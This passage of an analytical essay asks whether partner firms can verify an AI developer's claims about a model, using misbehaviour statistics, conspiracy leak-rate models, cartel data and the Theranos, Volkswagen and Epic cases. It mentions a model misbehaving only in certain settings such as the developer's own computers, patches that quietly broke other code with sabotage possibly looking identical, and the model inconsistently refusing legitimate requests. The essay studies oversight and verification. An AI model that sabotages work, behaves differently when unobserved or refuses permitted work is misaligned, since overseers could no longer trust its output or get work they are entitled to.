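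A careful partner would take a copy of its code made before any AI scan and give each model the same dollar budget. It would repeat each scan several times, since Tenable saw differences of up to 30% between identical runs, and have people review the findings without knowing which model produced them. Carlini and colleagues warned that models may simply remember flaws that are already public. Partners can avoid that problem by using their own private code that no model has trained on, which most independent researchers don't have. The main obstacles are that the comparison costs money and the partner may not need the answer. One Tenable analyst used $41,700 worth of tokens in a month on Mythos Preview alone.

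### Rare misbehaviour

Many safety claims are about things a model should almost never do, such as deleting a user's data or secretly sabotaging its work. Partners need a very large number of runs to test these claims.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run. The probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

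(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. So if n independent trials produce zero events, the upper 95% bound on the true rate is roughly 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, a partner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the partner would need about 300,000 such runs. Even that rate may be far too high for a model that handles millions of tasks a day.

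Having many partners makes rare behaviour easier to detect. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs on average, a firm that runs the model 10,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If fifty firms each do so, there is a 99% chance that at least one sees it. But a firm that sees it only once will probably attribute it to a bug, unless it learns that others have seen something similar.

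The calculation also assumes that people recognise misbehaviour when it happens. Cloudflare let Mythos write some of its own patches, and a few of those that went out fixed the original bug while "quietly breaking something else". There is no suggestion that the model did this on purpose, but deliberate sabotage might look much the same.

A thousand runs on similar code also provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials, because they may all fail to trigger the same problem. If a model misbehaves only when it has access to the developer's own research computers, partners could run it any number of times elsewhere without finding out.

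### What the interface does not reveal

A partner with black-box access cannot see how the developer made the model. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these abilities emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The claim matters for predicting whether other companies' models will soon acquire the same abilities. But a model secretly trained on thousands of hacking exercises might behave identically, so no partner could refute the statement by testing the model.

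A partner, however skilled or hostile, also cannot use the model to check a developer's claims about its internal incidents, unfavourable test results, stronger unreleased models or pace of research.

### Whether every partner has the same model

A partner that tests "Mythos Preview" can confirm claims only about the version it received. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version from the stronger one that Glasswing participants received in April, and says that some benchmark results came from the early version. This confused the public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early version.

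In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported a difference between versions of a model. The newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That improvement alone could be luck, since a gap at least that large in the newer version's favour would occur about 18% of the time if the two were equally good. But the newer version also completed the industrial range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates could change without a new model release.

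Safeguards can differ too. Cloudflare's copy lacked the extra protections that Anthropic puts on its public models, but it still sometimes refused legitimate requests, and its refusals were inconsistent. In one case it declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Two partners could therefore honestly report different results, and a partner that got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the cause was a weak model, a refusal or a hidden restriction.

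*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to check whether an interface serves the model it names. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to estimate whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different output from the original. These differences need not indicate fraud, since a provider may compress a model to save money.

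The method works for Llama because Meta publishes the weights, so anyone can run a trusted copy. Glasswing partners have no such copy of Mythos. Two of them could send identical prompts and compare the answers, which might reveal that they had different versions, but not which version Anthropic had described in its system card. They would also need many samples, because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Since Anthropic retains partners' data by default, a dishonest developer in its position could learn to recognise the test prompts and answer them with the model it had described.

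## How fast shared secrets leak

A partner that notices a false claim may keep the discovery to itself for weeks or years. Mowshowitz wrote in April that "we would probably already know" if Anthropic was lying, assuming that so many firms could not keep such a secret for long. Whether he was right depends on the leak rate, which is the probability that a given person or firm discloses a shared secret in a year.

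David Robert Grimes, a physicist who worked in cancer research at Oxford, produced the best-known estimate of a leak rate. According to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot*, believers in scientific conspiracies often wrote to him, and he decided to calculate whether the large groups such conspiracies would need could keep a secret.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposed that N people share a secret and mostly want to keep it. Any one of them can end it, either by telling the public or by making a mistake. If N stays constant, his formula is:

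L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here L(t) is the probability that the secret has come out within t years, and p is the probability that a given person leaks it in a given year. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one person leaks within a year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which Grimes called φ. He then treated φ as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks happen at random at a steady rate φ, the chance of none in t years is exp(−tφ), so L(t) = 1 − exp(−tφ).

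To estimate p, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed PRISM, the agency's programme for spying on internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service had watched Black men with syphilis without treating them. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI revealed that many of the bureau's forensic tests were unsound.

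Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure, L, had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, he counted 30,000 people and six years. If L is 0.5, then tφ = ln 2, or about 0.693, so with t = 6, φ is about 0.116. Then (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.884, so p is about 4.09 in a million.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
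| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure for the rest of the paper, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. He asked how many people could keep a secret for a century with at most a 5% chance of exposure. Setting L = 0.05 and t = 100 gives φ = −ln(0.95)/100, or about 0.000513. Dividing this by 4.09 in a million gives a maximum N of about 125 people. The same steps give a limit of 2,521 people for five years.

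Grimes concluded that if the Moon landing had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known, the secret would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. In his model, smaller groups keep secrets much longer. If only the 22,000 staff of two public health agencies were hiding the dangers of vaccines, the chance of exposure would take almost 35 years to reach 95%.

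### The published correction

Grimes also tried to account for secret-keepers dying. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into an equation that works only for a constant one. His curves for shrinking groups therefore showed the probability that a secret had leaked rising and then falling, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again.

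He fixed this on 1 March in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the leak rate over time instead of multiplying the latest rate by t:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

Both equations give the same answer when the group stays the same size, so the limit of 125 people for a century stands. The correction changed a result about one-off events whose participants gradually die. The paper had put the 5% threshold at about 650 participants, but according to the corrected text, about 1,328 would pass it within ten years.

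### Applying it to partner companies

If 20 people at each of Glasswing's first 50 or so partners know that a claim is false, about 1,000 people share the secret. If each has a 4.09-in-a-million chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak is about 0.05% in the 41 days from the launch on 7 April to 18 May, and about 0.4% in a full year.

On these figures, a year without a leak gives an outsider almost no evidence that the claim is true. A reader who began by thinking there was a 20% chance that the claim was false would still put the chance at 19.9% after that year. If all 200 organisations that had joined by June had 20 informed staff each, the chance of a leak in a year would still be only 1.6%. The best-known model of how secrets leak therefore doesn't support the view that a lie about Mythos would have come out by now.

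Even the FBI figure, the highest of the three, does not support the argument. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 2.4% chance of leaking within 41 days and about a 20% chance within a year.

The formula also has a flaw that matters for short periods. It uses φ as a yearly rate of leaks, but φ is the probability that at least one person leaks in a year, so it can't exceed one. If 1,000 people each leaked something once a month, there would be 12,000 leaks a year, but the formula would use a rate of one. L therefore can't exceed 1 − exp(−t), which is about 15% for two months (t = 1/6) and 63% for a year, even if all 1,000 people are certain to talk. The correction left this cap in place.

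Nobody can use this formula to show that a secret would probably have come out within two months, whatever they assume about the people keeping it. The cap also weakened Grimes's own case, because it overstated how long his largest conspiracies would last. He calculated that if eight drug companies with 714,000 employees suppressed a cancer cure, exposure would become 95% likely after about 3.2 years. Without the cap, the result would have been about one year.

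A simpler formula avoids the problem by letting each person leak independently at a steady rate p:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The two formulas agree closely when pN is small, as it is for 1,000 people at four in a million. But the simpler one can also describe secrets that leak fast. For 1,000 people to have a 90% chance of leaking a secret within two months, pNt must equal ln 10, or about 2.3, so p must be about 1.4% a year. That is more than 3,000 times the PRISM figure and 56 times the FBI figure.

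A leak rate of 1.4% a year, or about one informed person in 70 disclosing the secret each year, is not obviously absurd. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought a rate of four in a million was far too low for real people, given how much they gossip. But most gossip never reaches a reporter, and a leak can correct the public's view of a model only if it reaches one.

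### How reliable the estimate is

Grimes deliberately chose a low leak probability, p, to show that large conspiracies fail even if their members are very good at keeping secrets. Underestimating p made his conclusion safer, but it also makes silence look like weaker evidence of honesty than it is.

The number of people who knew is the biggest source of error. Grimes's figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's whole workforce, and Robbins suggested that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. The estimated chance that any one person leaks is roughly inversely proportional to this number, so a figure of 300 would raise it from four in a million to about 0.04% a year. For the FBI, Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents had done the hair analysis the scandal is best known for. Using 28 would raise the estimate to about 0.4% a year.

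Often, only a few people understand a large secret project. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* cited a 1945 Life magazine article about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project had about 129,000 workers, but Life estimated that only a few dozen people knew its full meaning and perhaps another thousand knew it involved atoms.

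The calculation for Glasswing is therefore unfair to Mowshowitz, because it applies a leak rate averaged over everyone at the NSA, most of whom may have had nothing to leak, to 1,000 people who all know the secret. The chance that one of them leaks within 41 days is about 4.5% if p is 0.04%, and nearly 40% if p is 0.4%. The choice of headcount can therefore change the answer by a factor of several hundred.

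The dates are uncertain too. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin was available and, in his view, the study became unethical. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the men had been deceived since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Using that duration would lower the Tuskegee figure from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

Hagen then goes too far, arguing that this one case refutes the paper because nobody can dismiss similar secrets once one shared by several thousand people has lasted 40 years. Even with p at 4.09 in a million, the formula gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so a single long-lived example is not surprising.

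Grimes also assumes that each secret had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, which is hard to defend because a secret can come out early through bad luck. If PRISM's chance of exposure had reached only 10% by 2013, p would be about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of the estimate that Grimes treats as a lower bound.

Three cases are too few to settle any of this, especially when one gives a figure 60 times the others. Robbins made this objection in the discussion nmrqip started. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that there had been no estimates before these three. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the paper, but its p is still too uncertain to use for anything precise.

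### The secrets nobody knows about

All three cases are secrets that came out. The philosopher David Coady, whose argument Hagen develops, points out that nobody can give an example of a secret that people have kept to this day. Because we cannot count the secrets that were kept, we cannot know what fraction of secrets leak.

Suppose 500 people kept a secret for six years before one of them leaked it. That is one leak in 3,000 person-years, or about 0.03% per person per year. If nine other groups of the same size kept similar secrets for the same six years without a leak, the true rate is one leak in 30,000 person-years, a tenth as high.

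Grimes accepted that using only exposed secrets might make p too high, but thought his generous headcounts, which lower p, more than made up for it. He may be right, but no one knows how large the headcount error is.

The scandals also show that a leak does not always end a secret, although the formula assumes that one is enough. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden did. Their warnings had little effect, partly because they could not prove as much as Snowden, who had documents. Doctors had published the Tuskegee study in medical journals for years, and nothing happened when a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about it to two major newspapers.

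An anonymous complaint from one engineer at a partner company could easily go the same way, since Anthropic could answer that the engineer had used the model badly. A named firm that published its test results would be much harder to ignore. Verification depends on the rate at which partners produce evidence that outsiders would believe, which must be lower than the rate at which their staff talk.

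### Colleagues, customers and rivals

The formula treats 1,000 people as 1,000 separate chances of a leak. But 20 people on the same company's security team share a manager, a legal department and a sense of what their employer would tolerate. Most of them will stay silent if the company does, and if it decides to publish, it will make one announcement for all 20. The 50 partners may therefore be closer to 50 independent chances than to 1,000.

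With fewer firms, each must leak at a higher rate to give the same chance of exposing a false claim. Under the simpler formula, a 90% chance of exposure within two months requires a leak rate of about 28% per firm per year with 50 firms, or about 7% with 200. These figures still assume that the firms decide independently. If they shared a reason to stay silent, a leak would be less likely than the figures suggest.

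Unlike a conspirator, a disappointed customer has also done nothing wrong, and it can tell people that a model raises too many false alarms without taking the risks Snowden took. Partners should therefore be more willing to talk than people at the NSA, but they also have less reason to. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors because he believed the FBI was convicting people with bad science, and few engineers would do that over an inflated benchmark score.

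The philosopher M. R. X. Dentith has criticised Grimes for using leakers who were not conspirators. Whitehurst had taken no part in the fraud he exposed, and Buxtun learned about Tuskegee through his job. Hagen replies that they were still insiders. This makes the data more relevant to partner companies, because a partner that discovers an exaggeration is also an insider who had no part in it.

Grimes gives everybody the same probability of leaking, p, but some people gain by exposing a secret. Hagen cites Ted Goertzel's observation that Soviet astronomers tracked the Moon landing. They were few, but they had the equipment to detect a hoax and strong reason to announce one. A rival like Google could likewise expose a model that did not work at all, as spor argued in April. Leak rates based on loyal government employees do not apply to such cases.

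### What price-fixing cartels add

Price-fixing cartels, in which companies secretly agree to keep prices high, are in some ways a closer comparison because they involve firms rather than individual officials. Economists have studied hundreds of cases. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) collects most of the estimates of how likely the authorities are to catch a cartel in a given year. The figure for developing countries comes from a study cited in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei).

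| Cartels studied | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | About 13% |
| European Union, 1985–2009 | Mostly 10–20% |
| United States, 1970–2009 | 9–23% |
| Spain, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 | 24% |

Most of these estimates come from how long cartels lasted before the authorities found them. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, its average life in years is one divided by that chance. Most studies find that discovered cartels lasted five to seven years on average, which implies a roughly 14–20% chance of ending each year.

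Harrington and Wei show that this is the chance of a cartel ending for any reason. Let c be the probability that a cartel collapses by itself in a given year, and d the probability that the authorities discover it. The cartel survives the year with probability (1 − c)(1 − d). Economists can estimate this product from data on how long cartels lasted, but they can't estimate c and d separately. Allowing for undiscovered cartels, Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both. If cartels never collapsed by themselves, d would be 17%. If 10% of them collapsed each year, d would be about 8%. Many economists, including Harrington by his own admission, had treated the whole figure as the chance of getting caught.

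Their analysis also makes Coady's objection more precise. If all cartels are equally likely to be discovered, the discovered ones are a representative sample, and their average life is an accurate estimate for all cartels. In practice the odds differ, which creates two biases. Cartels that are easy to catch are overrepresented and tend to be short-lived, which lowers the average. Stable cartels are also overrepresented because authorities have more years to find them, and this raises the average. The biases partly cancel out, and García-Verdugo and colleagues report that the average life of discovered cartels is probably at most 10% too long or 15% too short. But the share of cartels that are never discovered could be anything from almost none to almost all.

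A secret about an AI model can also end without a leak if people stop caring about it. Once Mythos 5 had replaced Mythos Preview, a partner that had found that the April claims were inflated had less reason to say so. A leak rate calculated from how long secrets last will be too high if some of them ended because they became irrelevant.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a different method, taken from ecology. Ecologists estimate the size of a wild animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many they catch again. Ormosi treated firms that the European Commission had caught in a cartel as the marked animals, and used repeat offenders to estimate the chance of catching a firm that was still colluding. That chance was below 20% in all but three of the years from 1985 to 2005, and often below 10%. Firms that are never caught are presumably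 better at hiding, so these estimates are also upper limits.

Some evidence suggests that cartels can last a long time when nobody tries to stop them. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen modelled Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal, and allowed for cartels missing from the records. They estimated that cartels tended to persist once formed, and that almost every industry had one by the end of the period. Legal cartels had much less to hide, so the study cannot provide a leak rate, but it does show that there may be far more cartels than the known cases suggest.

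Comparing cartels with partner companies requires converting a cartel's chance of discovery into a rate per member. Ormosi's data cover 492 firms in 110 cases, or about 4.5 firms per cartel. If a cartel has a 13–17% chance of discovery each year, and one of its members is always the source, each firm exposes it at a rate of about 3–4% a year.

The real rate must be lower, because authorities also find cartels through raids and customer complaints, and some of that 13–17% is cartels falling apart. But unlike an honest partner, cartel members profit from silence and face fines if they confess. Governments offset this with leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a member that comes forward. No agency looks for exaggerated AI claims among Glasswing's partners or rewards the first partner to report them.

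### A range for partner firms

For a partner that knows a claim is false and regards what it knows as confidential, a leak rate of 0.1% to 4% per year seems defensible. The top of the range comes from the cartels, and the middle and bottom come from Grimes's cases. The FBI figure, applied to 20 informed staff, gives about 0.5% per firm per year, and PRISM gives about 0.8% if 300 people knew about it. Those figures would fall to around 0.1% if, for each secret that came out, several similar ones were never exposed. The limits are rough, but 1% is a reasonable working figure.

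The range leaves out two kinds of case, neither of which involves a firm deciding whether to break a confidence. If a model did not work at all, a rival might announce the failure within days, and these data put no limit on how fast that could happen. Partners may also publish mild criticism openly, as Tenable did.

The table shows what the range implies if 50 partners all know that a claim is false and decide independently whether to speak. The last two columns assume an initial suspicion of 20%.

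| Leak rate per firm per year | Chance that someone speaks within 41 days | Chance within a year | Suspicion after 41 silent days | Suspicion after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% | 19.9% | 19% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 19% | 13% |
| 4% | 20% | 86% | 17% | 3% |

Six weeks of silence is weak evidence at any leak rate in this range. A year of silence is much stronger evidence if the rate is near the top of the range, and with 200 informed firms, even a 1% annual rate per firm would give an 86% chance that someone speaks within a year. But Mowshowitz's "already" would hold with 90% confidence after two months only if each of the 50 firms had a leak rate of about 28% a year, seven times the highest rate that the cartel data support.

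## What business partners did in other industries

Leak rates don't show what makes a company want to reveal a secret. Informal verification needs partners that will speak up once they know a claim is false, and organisations faced that choice in three cases from medicine and the car industry. Partners of the blood-testing startup Theranos and of the carmaker Volkswagen had good reason to object, but said nothing publicly for years. A hospital that used software from the medical-records company Epic tested it and published the disappointing result.

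These cases are well known because the truth came out, so they cannot show how often partners speak up. Statistics on corporate fraud are a better guide.

### Walgreens, Pfizer and Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, said its devices could run any blood test on a few drops from a pricked finger. In 2010 Theranos offered the devices to Walgreens, an American drugstore chain. Walgreens signed a preliminary contract that year, agreeing to buy up to $50 million of test cartridges in advance and to lend the startup $25 million.

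Walgreens also hired Kevin Hunter, who ran a small laboratory consulting firm, to help evaluate the partnership. John Carreyrou describes Hunter's visit to Theranos that August in an excerpt from *Bad Blood* (2018) published by Knopf Doubleday. Hunter asked to see the laboratory, and Holmes refused. He also wanted Theranos to test his blood for vitamin D while he watched, and had arranged for Stanford Hospital to repeat the test that evening. Holmes said he had given too little notice, although he had asked two weeks earlier. Theranos had sent Walgreens a list of 192 tests that its devices could supposedly handle, but half of them needed methods that the devices did not use.

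One vitamin D result would have proved little about accuracy, but a company with a working device had no obvious reason to avoid the test. Walgreens also asked Johns Hopkins University to help with the evaluation. Theranos agreed to send the university a device but never did, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong*. Walgreens eventually obtained a prototype, but it gave results like "high" or "low" instead of numbers, which made them hard to compare with results from ordinary tests.

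Walgreens went ahead because it feared that Theranos would sign with a competitor, which Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *The Theranos Story, ch. 55* identifies as the drugstore chain CVS. Customers who later sued both companies made the same allegation in *Kimberly Toy v. Theranos Inc* (2016), and also alleged that Walgreens never told shoppers that its own consultant had wanted more information. A later filing in the case, *Kimberly Toy v. Theranos Inc* (2023), alleges that Walgreens sidelined Hunter for asking hard questions.

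Walgreens also believed that a more expert company had already checked the technology. Fortune (2021) reported from Holmes's trial that she had given Walgreens what she called "independent due diligence reports" from the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough. But Pfizer had turned Theranos down. Its scientist Shane Weber reviewed a Theranos study in 2008 and advised against any partnership, according to Redwood City Pulse. Dark Daily reported that he judged nine of the study's conclusions not believable. SFist (2021) quotes him as writing that Holmes gave "oblique, deflective or evasive non-informative answers" when he pressed her on technical flaws.

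Weber testified that the favorable report Holmes had sent to Walgreens was identical to one Theranos had sent to Pfizer in 2008, except that the Walgreens copy carried Pfizer's logo, according to Courthouse News. The two companies might have exposed the forgery by talking openly to each other, but Weber's own report was an internal document, and the public didn't learn what it contained until thirteen years later.

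In October 2015, Carreyrou, then a Wall Street Journal reporter, began a series of articles that drew on accounts from former Theranos staff and showed that the company ran only a small share of its tests on its own device. Walgreens learned of the problems from the press, according to *Walgreens' Execs Ignored Doubts in Theranos' Technology in Fear of Deal Crumbling* (Keown, 2016). By May 2016, Theranos had voided two years of results from the device (Mukherjee, 2016). Walgreens closed all 40 Theranos centres in its Arizona stores the next month, according to Fortune's *Walgreens Is Officially Cutting Ties With Theranos* (2016).

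Walgreens began to criticise Theranos loudly only after that. In November 2016 it was in a $140 million legal fight with its former partner, which Mukherjee (2016) describes in *Walgreens Trashes Theranos in Their Fiery $140 Million Lawsuit Battle*. Seven years later, Walgreens agreed to pay $44 million to settle customers' claims that it should have known about the faulty tests, according to the legal news service Law360. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025).

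Once the centres were open, anybody could have checked the tests by having blood drawn at Walgreens and again at an ordinary laboratory, as Hunter had planned to do. Walgreens was in the best position to arrange such comparisons on a large scale. It also had the most to lose from a bad result, because it was selling the tests in its own stores.

### Bosch and Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Bosch, a German parts maker, had supplied the engine software. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Both figures come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of the Bosch Class Action Settlement* (2017).

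In September 2015, days after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, the German newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that the company's internal investigation had found a 2007 letter from Bosch. In the letter, Bosch warned Volkswagen not to use the software in normal driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen said to be warned years ago about illegal emissions tricks* (2015). Another German paper reported that Volkswagen's own technicians had raised concerns in 2011, and Fortune (2015) noted that nobody had explained why the company failed to act on them.

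Documents that surfaced a year later are much less flattering to Bosch than this account, which suggests it had scruples but voiced them only in private. DW's *Bosch implicated in VW cheating* (2016) relays a report by German journalists that in March 2007 a Bosch employee advised Volkswagen to remove the description of the software's function from its official documentation. Volkswagen then cut the passage from the version it gave to US regulators. In June 2008 Bosch warned that further development of the software could cost Volkswagen its US certification. Fortune (2016) reported that, according to a court filing by car owners, Bosch demanded that month that Volkswagen cover Bosch's legal liability.

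If the filing is accurate, Bosch understood the risk well enough to want protection from it, yet kept supplying the software. Bosch called the owners' claims "wild and unfounded". It later agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle them but still denied wrongdoing, so no court has decided how much it knew.

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating had no relationship with the company. In 2013, a team at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit called the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Two Volkswagens polluted far more than they did in official tests. The group published the results in May 2014, and regulators investigated until Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. The engineers had not set out to catch a cheat and could not see the software, but they could get the cars.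 Their tests led to Volkswagen's admission after about two years, whereas Bosch had access to the code for eight years and did not expose the cheating.

Bosch's silence is poor evidence of how an honest partner would behave, because Bosch would have incriminated itself by speaking up. Few users of an AI model are in that position, although a company might be if it had helped to build the model or had resold it with claims it knew to be false.

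### A hospital and Epic's sepsis model

Epic's records software includes a tool that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic developed and validated the tool on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool, and its method for calculating scores was proprietary.

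Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, checked the tool against their own records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in a leading medical journal in June 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The researchers measured how well the tool's scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not.

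The Michigan researchers measured the tool's accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63.

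The researchers did not accuse Epic of making up its figures. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but that it had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. He thought that definition was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The curl team and Anthropic's outside reviewers likewise counted different things. In such cases, a partner can correct a misleading number without proving that anyone lied, which makes it easier to speak up.

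Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Later research described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses. Two hospitals could therefore have tested the tool honestly and carefully and reached opposite conclusions.

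Epic released a second version of its sepsis tool in November 2022, seventeen months after the Michigan paper. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic switched to an international clinical definition of sepsis and had the tool trained on each hospital's own data. Both changes address problems the critics had found, though the critics may not have prompted them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but still too many false alarms.

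Michigan Medicine needed nothing from Epic to do its study, because its records already contained the scores and the patients' outcomes. Its researchers advance their careers by publishing, so a disappointing result was nearly as useful to them as a good one. The hospital may have risked some of Epic's goodwill, but it was paying for a product that Epic wanted to keep selling. US law also limits the gag clauses that health-software companies can put in contracts.

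Publication still took twenty months after the data ended, and hospitals kept using the tool during that time. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but the literature contains only a handful of independent evaluations. Even so, a small chance per customer can be enough when customers decide separately. If each of 300 hospitals had a 1% chance of testing the tool and publishing the result, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Glasswing's defenders argue from the number of partners, and their argument does work in a case like this.

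### Who exposes corporate fraud

The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied a much larger set of cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed cases that courts had dismissed, cases that settled for under $3 million and others that looked frivolous. That left 216 alleged frauds, including those at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Most of these cases had settled without an admission of guilt, so some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes.

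The economists read about 800 news articles on each case to find who first revealed it. The company's own management or board did in 64 cases, and someone else did in the other 152. The right-hand column of the table gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
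| Short sellers (investors who bet on a price fall) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

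Clients and competitors together exposed seven frauds, fewer than any other group except shareholders and law firms. Banks, which often know a company's finances well, exposed none. The table does not list suppliers separately.

These shares do not measure how likely a partner who knows about a fraud is to report it. The partners' figure is low partly because many of the frauds were in company accounts, which customers cannot see. It may also leave out clients who tipped off a reporter in confidence, since the economists would have credited the newspaper.

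Financial rewards clearly made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The sample included only 17 healthcare cases, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

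People who spoke up without a reward were mostly worse off for it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with much reduced duties. Auditors are a closer match for partner companies because they have a business relationship to protect. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed it. Journalists tended to do better, since a scoop helped their careers. People who expected to suffer most presumably stayed quiet, so the harm from speaking up is probably greater than these numbers show.

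Customers and vendors seem to report fraud more often in figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so tips from customers and vendors uncovered about 14% of all the cases. Their shares of tips were the same in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

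In ACFE's cases, however, an employee was stealing from the employer or abusing its trust. A supplier who reports a manager for demanding bribes, usually through an email address or web form set up for such reports, is helping the manager's company. A partner that accuses a developer of lying is attacking the company itself, which won't welcome the accusation. The two sets of figures are consistent if business partners readily complain to someone who wants to hear it but seldom go public.

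### How much fraud nobody detects

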